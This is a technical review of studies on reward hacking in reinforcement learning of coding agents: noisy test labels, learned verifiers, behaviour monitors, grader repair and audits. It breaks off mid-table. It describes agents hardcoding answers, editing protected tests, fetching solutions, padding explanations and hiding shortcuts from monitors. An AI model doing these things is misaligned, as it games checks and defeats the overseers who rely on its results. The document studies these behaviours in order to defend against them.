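Shum and colleagues argue that a large and varied dataset lets a verifier learn what correctness looks like despite noisy labels. This argument is reasonable if the label errors are random and correct attempts still pass more often than wrong ones.

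More data doesn't correct label errors that follow a pattern. Suppose 60 patches in the training data hardcode the answer to the issue's example instead of fixing the bug, and 50 of them pass the tests. The verifier learns to give such patches an 83% chance of being correct, though none of them is. Training on twice as much data, with 100 passes out of 120, reinforces the same wrong estimate.

Mixing agents doesn't change this if the tests accept the shortcut from every agent. Mixing can even teach the verifier to reward shortcuts that the agent in training hasn't found yet. Rajan's audit found wrong patches among the passing trajectories released with R2E-Gym, one of the sources that Shum and colleagues used.

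Their cleaning mainly addresses overly strict tests. They dropped tasks on which no attempt succeeded, where such tests are common. Tasks whose tests accept almost anything stay in the data because many attempts pass.

Trajectory verifiers can also learn to reward cheating that leaves a correct patch. In the Qwen-Turbo records from *The Verification Horizon*, passing had a correlation of +0.054 with fetching the solution and −0.113 with changing the test setup. Training on these pass/fail labels would push a verifier slightly towards scoring the first behaviour higher and the second lower, although the labels don't record either behaviour. The correlations are weak, so other evidence in the trajectory could easily outweigh them.

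Some training methods reinforce the tests' mistakes by adding explanations that support them. To produce examples for Dockerless, Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model, GLM-5, judge each patch, and kept only verdicts that agreed with the test result. This filter discarded GLM-5's reasoning when it correctly rejected a wrong patch that had passed, but kept the reasoning when it wrongly accepted one. Hu and Chong had GPT-5.5 compare a passing and a failing attempt at the same issue and explain why one passed and the other failed. If the passing attempt was wrong, the explanation would be a detailed argument for bad code.

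Benchmark scores can hide these errors, because a verifier gets credit for accepting a stored answer if the benchmark's tests accept it too. To remove these errors, developers have to apply a strong check to passing examples before training the verifier, and to at least a sample of the test set.

### Other agents' attempts as training for the agent

Developers can also train the agent itself on other agents' trajectories. An agent that learns by imitation copies those attempts, so their quality and style directly affect what it does. A verifier instead learns to tell good attempts from bad ones, so it can use failures as well as successes.

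Pan and colleagues used largely the same trajectories to train both an agent and a verifier. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 491 successful attempts by Claude and GPT-4o, and it solved 15.3% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark. They then used this agent to produce 868 more successful attempts and fine-tuned the original model on all 1,359. The agent's success rate fell to 8.7%, although combining the two kinds of data improved the verifier.

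They suggest that a better training algorithm or a stronger starting model might have avoided the loss. Another possible cause is that an agent's own successes come disproportionately from easy tasks. Pan and colleagues observed this imbalance with a different agent program, where they limited the number of successful attempts per task in the training data. A limit of two per task left 62 of the 172 examples, and a smaller model trained on those did about as well as when trained on all of them.

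GRPO updates an agent on the assumption that it produced every attempt in the sampling group, so using another agent's attempts requires a correction for how likely the trained agent was to produce them. Training the verifier on mixed-policy data requires no such correction, because the agent still learns only from its own attempts, and the other agents' attempts affect only the scores the verifier gives.

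## Reinforcement learning against learned verifiers

The accuracy figures for R4P and SWE-RM come from attempts collected before any agent trained on those verifiers' scores, so they don't show how accurate the verifiers remain during training. Both research teams later trained agents with their verifiers, then used tests on new tasks to measure whether the agents' code had improved.

### Equal at selection, opposite in training

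Shum and colleagues found that two small, early verifiers were almost equally good at selection, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. The agent improved smoothly when trained with verifier A, but training with verifier B became unstable and collapsed. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and A was better calibrated.

Scores for 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen tasks suggest a reason. A mostly scored correct attempts high and incorrect ones low, while B often did the reverse, so its scores for correct and incorrect attempts overlapped. These comparisons are between attempts at the same task, which makes them more relevant to training than the pooled AUC figures. But they cover only eight tasks, and the attempts came from Qwen3-Coder-Max, a stronger model than the one the team trained by reinforcement learning.

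The experiment doesn't show what caused the collapse, because the two verifiers' training data differed in agents, task sources and the ratio of correct to incorrect attempts. To isolate the effect of the agent mixture, researchers would need two verifiers that differ only in that mixture, and several training runs with each, since a single run can become unstable for other reasons.

### Adding a learned score to the tests

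For their main experiment, Shum and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had first fine-tuned on their own collection of agent trajectories. It made 16 attempts at each task, with up to 100 steps per attempt. The tasks came from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, and the team removed those that were too easy or too hard. If *s* is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the reward is:

- 1 + *s* if the patch passes the tests
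- *s* if the agent finishes but the patch fails
- −0.5 + *s* if the agent doesn't finish

A passing attempt earns between 1 and 2, and a failing one at most 1, so every pass outranks every failure except for a possible tie at 1, however wrong SWE-RM's scores are. The learned score still decides the order among failures. For example, an unfinished attempt that SWE-RM scores at 0.9 earns 0.4, more than a finished failure that it scores at 0.3.

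The training algorithm, group sequence policy optimization, computes advantages in the same way as GRPO, so a failed attempt can receive positive reinforcement even when its group contains a pass. This could happen if SWE-RM gave a low score to the only passing attempt in a group of four and a high score to one polished failure.

| Attempt | SWE-RM's score | Advantage with tests alone | Combined reward | Advantage with combined reward |
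|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.3 | +1.73 | 1.3 | +1.47 |
| Polished failure | 0.8 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.38 |
| Other failure | 0.2 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| Other failure | 0.2 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.92 |

Training on the combined reward makes the polished failure more likely, even though the passing solution still ranks first. Training on tests alone would have made that failure less likely.

If all the attempts at a task fail, the tests contribute only the penalty for not finishing, so SWE-RM's scores largely determine the update. The agent is most likely to learn to exploit surface features that SWE-RM rewards on these tasks, though the team's difficulty filter presumably made such tasks less common. SWE-RM could also help when attempts pass, by giving less credit to a patch if it detects that the patch satisfies the tests with a stored answer.

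On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of the tasks with a single attempt at each, and the agent trained on tests alone solved 51.8%, a difference of 15 tasks. If the two agents' outcomes differed on 75 tasks, chance alone would give either agent a lead of 15 or more about one time in ten. Results on four other benchmarks make chance a less likely explanation, but they test the same trained agents, so they can't rule out luck in the training runs.

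| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On these benchmarks, SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests. The final agents were graded by tests not used in training, so this is good evidence that a learned verifier can remain useful throughout a training run. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on SWE-RM alone improved quickly at first and then fell behind. Shum and colleagues attribute this to errors in SWE-RM's scores. They didn't count how many wrong patches SWE-RM overrated early and late in training, so we can't tell whether the agent had learned to exploit those errors or the errors had only slowed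 it down.

The agent trained with the poorly calibrated verifier scored 8 to 15 percentage points below the one trained on tests. The paper doesn't report the agent's scores on these four benchmarks before training, so training may have damaged the agent or just failed to improve it. The poorly calibrated verifier, which was neither A nor B, learned from only 5,000 examples, all from Claude's attempts at SWE-rebench tasks, with two incorrect attempts for every correct one. SWE-RM learned from about twenty times as many examples, in a more varied mixture. The poorly calibrated verifier also had a lower AUC. Given these differences, poor calibration alone may not explain the agent's lower scores.

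### An agent trained only on R4P's verdicts

Xu and colleagues left tests out of the reward. Their agent, Mini-SE, is based on Qwen3-32B and never runs code. One of its two main tools finds a class, method or function by name, and the other replaces text in a file and discards any edit that causes a syntax error. The agent made eight attempts at each issue, and each patch received a reward of 1 if R4P judged it correct and 0 otherwise.

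Within 300 training steps, Mini-SE's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10.0 percentage points to 26.2%. The benchmark's tests measured this gain, so the agent had become better at repairing code as well as at earning R4P's reward.

R4P also remained useful for judging Mini-SE's patches. When it chose among 16 per task, the success rate rose to 32.8%. If Mini-SE had learned to write mainly wrong patches that R4P accepts, R4P would have had little basis for choosing the correct ones. The gain from selection is therefore stronger evidence against reward hacking than a rising reward is, but it doesn't show how R4P's false-positive rate changed. To measure that, the team would have had to compare R4P's verdicts with test results at several points in training.

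The issues came from R2E-Gym, which has tests for them, so the team could also have trained a second agent on those tests for comparison. Section 5.3 of the revised paper has a passage headed as a comparison of sandbox testing with model-based rewards, but it describes no agent trained on tests. It reports instead that the reward curve was stable and that the gradient norm, which measures the size of each update, was about 25% higher than for existing agents trained by reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues conclude that R4P's errors add noise but leave the overall direction of training correct. Neither observation establishes this. Rewards can rise steadily while an agent exploits its verifier, as they did when Qwen's static judges rewarded increasingly long web pages, and the size of an update does not show whether its direction is correct.

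The experiment also can't show that comparing patches made the reward better, because it didn't include an agent trained on point-wise verdicts. Some of the gain may come from the agent learning not to submit empty or broken patches. Mini-SE's tools were new to the base model, so it may have submitted many of these at first, and almost any verifier would discourage them. A run that rewarded every patch with a substantive and valid edit would measure how much of the ten points came from this.

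During training, 29 of 49 validation tasks ran into the benchmark's 30-minute time limit. Xu and colleagues use this to illustrate how slow testing can be, and they note that patches written by language models often contain inefficient code or endless loops. R4P never runs the patches, so it can't observe such a loop. The paper doesn't report whether R4P accepted the patches that timed out.

### Training with the true reward in view

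Nobody can determine with certainty whether every repository patch is correct, so studies of coding agents can't record exactly when reward and correctness diverge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where correctness can be checked exactly. A small program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the requested tool and the user's role. A language model then explains the decision by citing the features that caused it. Software can check all 124,416 combinations of feature values and find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision.

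The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that belong to one of these sets) with recall (the share of a set that the explanation cites). It also penalises explanations that are long or misstate the decision. The main experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 0.731 on 96 cases from unseen policies. After 150 steps with the true reward, two runs averaged 0.871.

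Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the training with seven kinds of flawed verifier and recorded the true reward of every attempt. Before training, they audited each verifier by measuring its selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. Where the table lists two final scores, they come from two separate runs.

| Verifier | Its flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
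|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores unnecessary features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores unnecessary features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the cited features | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
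| Coarse categories | Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | Uses a model to identify cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The model exploited the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers. The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision, so it doesn't penalize extra ones. The average number of citations grew from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. At the end of the first run, the verifier's average score on the test cases was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. The word count of the explanations had fallen slightly, so a length check would have missed the padding. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied have a similar weakness.

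The outcome-only verifier had the worst selection error but gave the model little opportunity to exploit it. Nearly every explanation stated the decision correctly, so the rewards within a group were equal and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The model learned almost nothing, and its true score drifted slightly below its starting value.

Random noise produced no growth in citations beyond the usual range, and the paper describes its effect as dilution. At 5%, it only slowed learning, but at 15% and 30% the model finished below its starting score and about as low as the models that had exploited the sufficiency verifier. Each percentage applies separately to all ten features, so at 15% the chance that a verifier misreads at least one feature is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. In an earlier version of the training that didn't limit the gradient's size, the same noise drove the true score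 down to 0.083. Random errors are easier to tolerate than exploitable ones only if they are moderate and the training is stable.

The other flaws did little harm. The outdated verifier scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average, but models trained on it did about as well as models trained on the true reward because it still ranked the explanations almost correctly. This suggests that Shum and colleagues' verifiers failed more because of ranking errors within a task than because of miscalibration.

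Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results with a formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that produce an update

Damage is the true score lost compared with training on the exact reward. β was 1.81 for verifiers that tend to score explanations too high and 0.77 for those that tend to score them too low. The formula explains why the outcome-only verifier did limited damage despite its selection error, although it predicts only about half of that run's damage. The researchers fitted the formula to 13 runs they had already completed.

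Only part of the pattern held when the experiments were repeated with different software, a second model and other settings. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. Overrating again did more harm than underrating, by a ratio of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5). An audit of this kind can therefore indicate that a verifier is exploitable without predicting how much an agent will exploit it.

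Two further results complicate such tests. Training against the sufficiency verifier lowered the score of Phi-3.5-mini, the second model, by only 0.017 when it started at 0.672, but by 0.087 when extra fine-tuning had first raised the starting score to 0.764. A trial with a weak agent may therefore miss a hack that a stronger one would learn. A benchmark can also hide a hack if it misses the same errors as the verifier. The researchers tested the models on access policies from real software, where citing nearly every feature happens to score well. The model that had learned to pad got the highest combined score there, 0.779, although its precision was tied for the lowest.

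The study's setup was much simpler than repository repair. Its models had at most about 4 billion parameters and wrote one short explanation each, and training updated only a small set of added parameters. A coding agent can vary its trajectory and patch in many more ways, and a verifier's errors on those trajectories and patches are much harder to list in advance.

### Updating the critic during training

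R4P stayed fixed while Mini-SE trained. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed verifier may become less reliable as the agent improves, and propose updating it periodically with results from well-tested issues. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for smaller programming problems that updates the verifier throughout training.

RLAC trains two language models against each other. A generator writes a program, and a critic proposes a test that the program is likely to fail. An external validator then checks whether the test exposes a real error. If it does, the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic earns 0. The method rests on the fact that a program is correct only if it passes every valid test:

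correctness = the lowest result, 0 or 1, over all valid tests

Nobody can run all possible tests, but a good critic can find one that the generator's code fails. As the generator learns to pass the critic's usual tests, the critic gets less reward and has to find other weaknesses.

To measure the value of updating the critic, Wu and colleagues also trained a generator against a frozen one. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. Some decline is natural because programs contain fewer errors as they improve. But the frozen critic's tests had also become minor variations of earlier ones, and the generator avoided them partly by simplifying its programs instead of fixing their errors.

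Updating the critic made little difference to the final programs. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the generator with the updated critic solved 93.3%, two problems more than the one with the frozen critic (92.1%). The untrained model had solved 91.5%.

RLAC also did better on average than training with a fixed reward model. The figures below are averages across several programming benchmarks for two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

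| Training | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| Fixed reward model | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Tests | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| RLAC | 53.2% | 56.6% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the fixed reward model's poor results to reward hacking. They cite the instruction-tuned model's drop on HumanEval from 91.5% to 89.0%, but its score on MBPP, another benchmark, rose from 82.8% to 86.0%. The same results could occur without reward hacking if training with the verifier did little to improve the model, or improved it on some kinds of problem at the expense of others.

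An experiment with short biographies gives a clearer example of an agent avoiding a frozen critic. The generator trained against the frozen critic reached 82.5% factual accuracy, slightly above the 81.7% reached with the updated critic, but it did so by writing less. Its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 with the updated critic and 19.6 before training. Replacing the validator's answers with random ones lowered accuracy to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%, so the method needs a reliable validator as well as an adaptable critic.

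That validator would be hard to build for repository issues because it would have to decide whether each proposed test checks something the issue requires. In Rajan's audit, most of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the developers' own fix. If the validator accepts such tests, the critic earns reward for rejecting correct repairs and learns to write more tests that do so.

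### Learned scores only between equal test results

A different remedy leaves the verifier's errors in place and limits how much they can affect the reward. In *behavioural self-rewarding*, the method in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, tests decide whether an attempt passes. The policy in training then compares pairs of its own attempts at the same task, but only if both passed or both failed. For each pair, it picks the attempt with the better debugging behaviour and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong. Software combines these choices into a value *q* between −1 and 1 for each attempt and sets small differences to zero. The reward is:

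- 1 + *a*₁*q* for a pass
- *a*₀*q* for a failure

The constants *a*₀ and *a*₁ add up to less than 1, so every pass gets a higher reward than every failure. In the main experiments, *a*₀ was 0.15 and *a*₁ was 0, so all passes got the same reward.

SWE-RM's formula gives almost the same guarantee about order, but under it a failed attempt can receive a reward of up to 1, compared with at most 0.15 here. The values of *q* also sum to zero within each set of failures, so if one of eight attempts passes, the average reward is 0.125. The best failure's advantage is then at most +0.03, compared with +1 for the pass. If all eight fail, the highest possible advantage is +0.17.

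These advantages stay small because the training method compares each reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Basic GRPO does divide by it, which would scale up the differences between rewards in groups where every attempt fails, so the limit of 0.15 would not keep the advantages small there.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on R2E-Gym tasks. The table gives each trained agent's success rate, averaged over three evaluations.

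| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests alone | SWE-bench Verified, self-rewarding | SWE-bench Live, tests alone | SWE-bench Live, self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

The gains are small but consistent. Repeating the evaluation measures variation in how an agent performs but not variation between training runs, which could account for some of the differences. In a control run that gave failures random rewards of the same size, the agent solved 30.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, about the same as with tests alone, so the rankings seem to contain useful information. The comparisons added about 20% to the training time, but even 400 steps with tests alone gave a lower score than 270 steps with self-rewarding.

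Some of that information comes from outside the policy. When the model acts as judge, it also sees the developers' fix, which the agent never sees while working. The judge can then recognise that a failed attempt was editing the right function, even if it couldn't have worked out the repair itself. The paper doesn't report a run where the fix is withheld from the judge, so it doesn't show how well the policy can judge its attempts unaided.

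The judge changes along with the agent, as RLAC's critic does, but no validator corrects it. Every ten steps, the researchers compared 200 of its choices with those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, where guessing would score about 0.5. Late in training it fell somewhat, possibly because the policy had begun to favour its own habits or because its attempts had become more alike and harder to rank.

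An agent could also exploit the judge's instructions, which draw attention to the number of commands run after the last edit, by adding checks that test nothing. There is little sign that the self-rewarded agent did this. It averaged 0.80 tests per attempt, compared with 0.75 for the other agent, and encountered slightly fewer errors.

Behavioural self-rewarding is easier to apply to repositories than RLAC because it doesn't require checking that new tests are valid. It also limits the harm if the judge is wrong. But it can't reduce the reward for a wrong patch that passes the original tests. In the main version, that patch earns 1, the same as a correct repair and far more than any honest attempt that fails. An adversarial critic could expose the patch by finding an input on which it breaks, provided the validator can determine the correct result.

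## Controlled experiments on test-graded training

A training record can show that an agent used shortcuts, but not what it would have learned from a better grader. To find that out, researchers have to train copies of the same model, varying only the grader or the response to a suspected hack.

### Training on leaky tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether ordinary gaps in a test suite harm a model trained on it. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A companion set, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 exercises. The original tests gave the reward in one version of the training, and the extra tests replaced them in the other. Each version ran five times for 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison,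 fixing the measure and the threshold for harm before the runs began.

The trained models then attempted 292 new exercises, and Zhang graded all their answers with extra tests. The models trained on the extra tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of the exercises than those trained on the original tests. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half of Zhang's threshold of 1.5. The difference also stayed within the threshold for two other models, with 1.3 and 1 billion parameters.

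This bound is less reassuring because the models' gains from training were also small. Training raised the Qwen model's success rate by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the average gain.

The extra tests have faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded attempts that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Of these, 47.57% were wrong programs under written rules that a human reviewer had approved. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The experiment therefore compares a suite that accepts some wrong programs with one that rejects some acceptable ones, and harm from the second suite could hide harm from the first.

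The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and Zhang could predict which exercises would be most affected. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and measured how many of the passing programs failed the extra tests. On the 77 exercises this audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

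However, the false positives didn't become more common. They made up about 15% of rewarded attempts in both the first and last quarters of training (another count in the paper is 8.82% overall), and their share didn't grow when training continued to 800 steps. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests rewarded mistakes the models were already making and didn't teach them to exploit the tests.

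The wrong programs still received plenty of reinforcement. In 11.9% of the sampling groups with at least one pass, every pass was a false positive, so only wrong programs had a positive advantage. Systematic false positives could ruin a model in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, but there a single trigger word earned the reward on every problem. Each of Zhang's wrong programs earned it on only one exercise, and even on the exercise with the largest persistent cluster, all 55 wrong programs were different. A mistake rewarded on only one exercise has little chance to spread. If that explains the small effect, shortcuts that work on many tasks, such as changing the tests, should do more damage. Zhang's experiment can't test this, because its models wrote short programs and had no test files to change.

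On the 47 new MBPP exercises whose original tests were leaky, Zhang found that the models trained on the extra tests led by 1.60 points, compared with 0.03 on the exercises with sound tests. This is only weak evidence of local harm, because five exercises accounted for 60% of the difference and the other two models didn't clearly repeat the pattern.

### Three responses to a suspected hack

Three research teams have tested defences that inspect attempts for reward hacking during training. The defences differ most in what they do to the reward of an attempt they catch.

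| | Behaviour monitor | Environment repair | Budgeted audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Known shortcuts in the trajectory | Signs of cheating when the submitted code runs | Passing attempts that fail a strong check |
| Reward for a caught attempt | Reduced | Unchanged, but the repaired grader rejects the shortcut from then on | Lower than for an ordinary failure |
| Extra work | Reading every trajectory and updating the list of shortcuts | Extra test runs, and a model that writes repairs | Strong checks on a fraction of the passes |
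| Who counts the remaining hacks | The same monitor | A separate check that training never uses | The same strong check, applied to every attempt |

### Penalties from a behaviour monitor

*The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that the Qwen team built to penalise its agent's shortcuts after cataloguing them. The monitor reads the agent's commands, network access, the files it opened and edited, and its final patch. It looks for patterns such as opening the original pull request or searching for the commit that contains the fix. When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, training penalises the tokens in that attempt.

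The list of patterns grows during training. At regular intervals, the team samples trajectories from the current agent, favouring those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. A reviewing agent searches them for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list. The review must include passing trajectories that did not set off the monitor, because a shortcut missing from the list would be among them.

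The team trained one Qwen-Turbo agent with the monitor and one without it, then ran both on three benchmarks. A clean pass is an attempt that passes the tests without setting off the monitor, and a hacked pass is one that passes the tests but sets off the monitor. The table shows each result as a share of all attempts, with the unmonitored agent first in each cell. The last column is the sum of the other two.

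| Benchmark | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The monitored agent passed the tests less often on every benchmark, but hardly any of its passes set off the monitor. Someone comparing only raw pass rates would have preferred the unmonitored agent. The unmonitored agent's clean pass rate dropped sharply late in training, while its raw pass rate could stay high.

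The 20-point rise in clean passes doesn't mean that the monitored agent became that much better at repairing code. The clean rate counts every flagged attempt as a failure, even if the agent could have solved the task honestly. The unmonitored agent passed about 65% of its unflagged attempts, and the monitored agent about 61%. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, since the agents may have used shortcuts mainly on hard tasks. A better test would run both agents in an environment that blocks the shortcuts and compare how many tasks they solve.

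The same monitor penalises hacks in training and counts them in the results, so a shortcut it misses goes unpenalised and is recorded as a clean pass. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, found that penalties can teach a model to keep using shortcuts but hide them. An independent review of the monitored agent's clean passes would show how much missed shortcuts affect the Qwen results.

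### Repairing the grader during training

Lu and colleagues propose repairing the grader when an attempt is caught exploiting it, so that the same shortcut fails afterward. The caught attempt keeps its full reward.

Their detector ignores what the model writes about its work. It checks whether an attempt edited protected test files, read data it shouldn't have used, or interfered with how the tests compare and count results. It also reruns the code in a clean copy of the environment. When a passing attempt fails one of these checks, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model proposes a repair, such as locking the test files or moving stored answers out of reach. The repair takes effect only if it meets three conditions:

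- the task description and the existing test requirements stay the same
- the attempts that triggered the repair now fail
- the reference solution and earlier unflagged passes still pass

These conditions also protect against false alarms. Suppose the detector flags a correct program because it ran slowly. The second condition requires a repair to make that program fail. But a sound test that rejects a correct program should also reject the reference solution, which the third condition forbids. In two of the repair runs, false alarms on correct attempts triggered 448 repair jobs, and the conditions blocked every one.

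The argument depends on the repaired tests scoring all correct solutions the same. A new test that checks for an arbitrary detail of the reference solution could reject a correct program and still meet all three conditions. Tests written to strengthen SWE-bench Verified have had this fault, so repairs that add tests need more caution than repairs that lock files.

The experiments used 256 programming problems packed into small repositories, with eight kinds of deliberate weakness. The agent was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned it on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of hacking, so it didn't have to discover hacking by itself. Reinforcement learning then ran for 160 steps.

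The table shows the average share of training attempts that were hacks, and the results on 120 new tasks with unrepaired weaknesses. The model made eight attempts at each new task, and the last column (Pass@8) gives the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt. A separate check not used in training identified the hacks.

| Response to flagged attempts | Hacks during training | Hacks on new tasks | Pass@8 on new tasks |
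|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | – | 0.00% | 24.17% |
| None | 36.90% | 83.02% | 21.67% |
| Remove the task from training | 44.62% | 89.38% | 21.67% |
| Give the attempt no reward | 0.14% | 0.00% | 38.33% |
| Leave the attempt out of the update | 0.23% | 0.10% | 40.00% |
| Repair the grader | 0.06% | 0.00% | 46.67% |
| Repair the grader after a 50-step delay | 0.38% | 0.21% | 39.17% |

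Without a defence, the model learned to hack and solved no more of the new tasks than before training. Hacking emerged 2.4 times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, which fits the large advantage GRPO gives a rare pass.

Removing flagged tasks during training failed because a single false alarm was enough to remove a task. If a detector wrongly flags 1.5% of correct attempts, a task with 16 correct attempts has about a one-in-five chance of removal each time it comes up. By step 55, 251 of the 256 tasks were gone. Filtering out faulty tasks before training avoids this problem because tasks don't risk removal again each time they come up.

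Giving flagged attempts no reward stopped the hacking but also penalized correct programs that ran too slowly in the clean environment. More than ten times as many correct solutions as hacks lost their reward. Leaving flagged attempts out of the update avoided this, but 18.2% of sampling groups then had no differences in reward to learn from.

The evidence that repair beats the other successful defences is weaker. Repair solved eight more of the 120 new tasks than leaving flagged attempts out, and ten more than giving them no reward. Lu and colleagues describe 20 training runs in total, all with the same random seed, but each headline result compares one undefended run with one repair run. Hacking was 36.9% without a defence and 0.06% with repair, and Pass@8 was 21.7% without a defence and 46.7% with repair.

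Such differences are uncertain. The run with delayed repairs had almost no hacking in training, yet it solved nine fewer tasks than the run with immediate repairs. With a 20-step delay, the difference was only two tasks. Either the early repairs mattered a lot, or single runs can differ by nine tasks for unrelated reasons. The more secure finding is that every defence in the table that kept hacking rare led to far more solved tasks than no defence.

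The repairing model wrote 11 repairs, and software copied structural changes to similar repositories 341 times. This took 0.49 hours of GPU time, compared with 108 to 196 hours for a whole training run. Repairs would probably take longer on large projects with slow tests. A version without reference solutions instead protected earlier passes that had not been flagged, and it reached 45.83% Pass@8.

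Late repairs were less effective. Lu and colleagues trained a model that was already hacking heavily for another 80 steps with grader repair. Hacking fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps on the training tasks, where shortcuts no longer worked, but 85.73% of the model's attempts on new tasks with unrepaired graders were still hacks.

### Finding gaps by running several attempts

Locking files doesn't help when the tests check too little. Lu and colleagues studied this separately on 32 tasks with protected files but only two or three test cases each. One task asked for the largest value of a formula, and the answer to both public examples, 3 and 7, was 1. The model learned to answer 1 for every number of the form 2ᵏ − 1, which is wrong for 15.

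To find such gaps, the researchers generated five new inputs from the task description and ran the passing attempts on them. If the outputs differed, at least one attempt had to be wrong, and the repairing model wrote new tests using expected answers from the reference solution. Like group-wise verification, this method compares several attempts at one task, but it compares the programs' outputs instead of their code. Both methods struggle to catch errors that every attempt shares, so the researchers also checked whether answers shared by all the attempts violated the task description.

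Over 60 training steps, the new tests reduced hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%. The share of single attempts that solved a new task was similar, 13.02% without the new tests and 13.85% with them. As in Zhang's study, wrong programs that passed sparse tests inflated the reward without a clear loss of ability in a short run. In the main repair experiment, by contrast, shortcuts could spread between repositories, and the undefended model's ability to solve new tasks suffered.

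### Strong checks where hacks earn most

Li and colleagues assume that developers have a reliable strong check but lack the resources to run it on every passing attempt. They ask which attempts to check and what reward a caught hack should get.

The method audits sampling groups with the fewest passes first, because an unnoticed hack has the largest advantage there. At each training step, it applies the strong check to every pass in a group before moving to the next, and it stops after checking a fixed fraction of all passes, about 30% in the main experiments. The number of checks therefore falls as hacks disappear and fewer attempts pass.

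For the caught hacks, they use what they call a reflected penalty:

reward for a caught hack = 2 × failure reward − pass reward

This puts a detected hack as far below an ordinary failure as an undetected hack was above it. Suppose a group of 16 attempts has four hacks that pass and twelve failures, and the grader gives 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for a failure. The mean is 1.25, so each hack has an advantage of +2.25 and each failure has an advantage of −0.75, before any division by the standard deviation.

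If the strong check catches the hacks and gives them the ordinary failure reward of 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal. Every advantage is then zero, so training does not discourage the hacks. The reflected penalty instead gives each hack a reward of 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5, which lowers the mean reward to −0.25.

| Treatment of the four hacks | Reward for a hack | Advantage of a hack | Advantage of a failure |
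|---|---|---|---|
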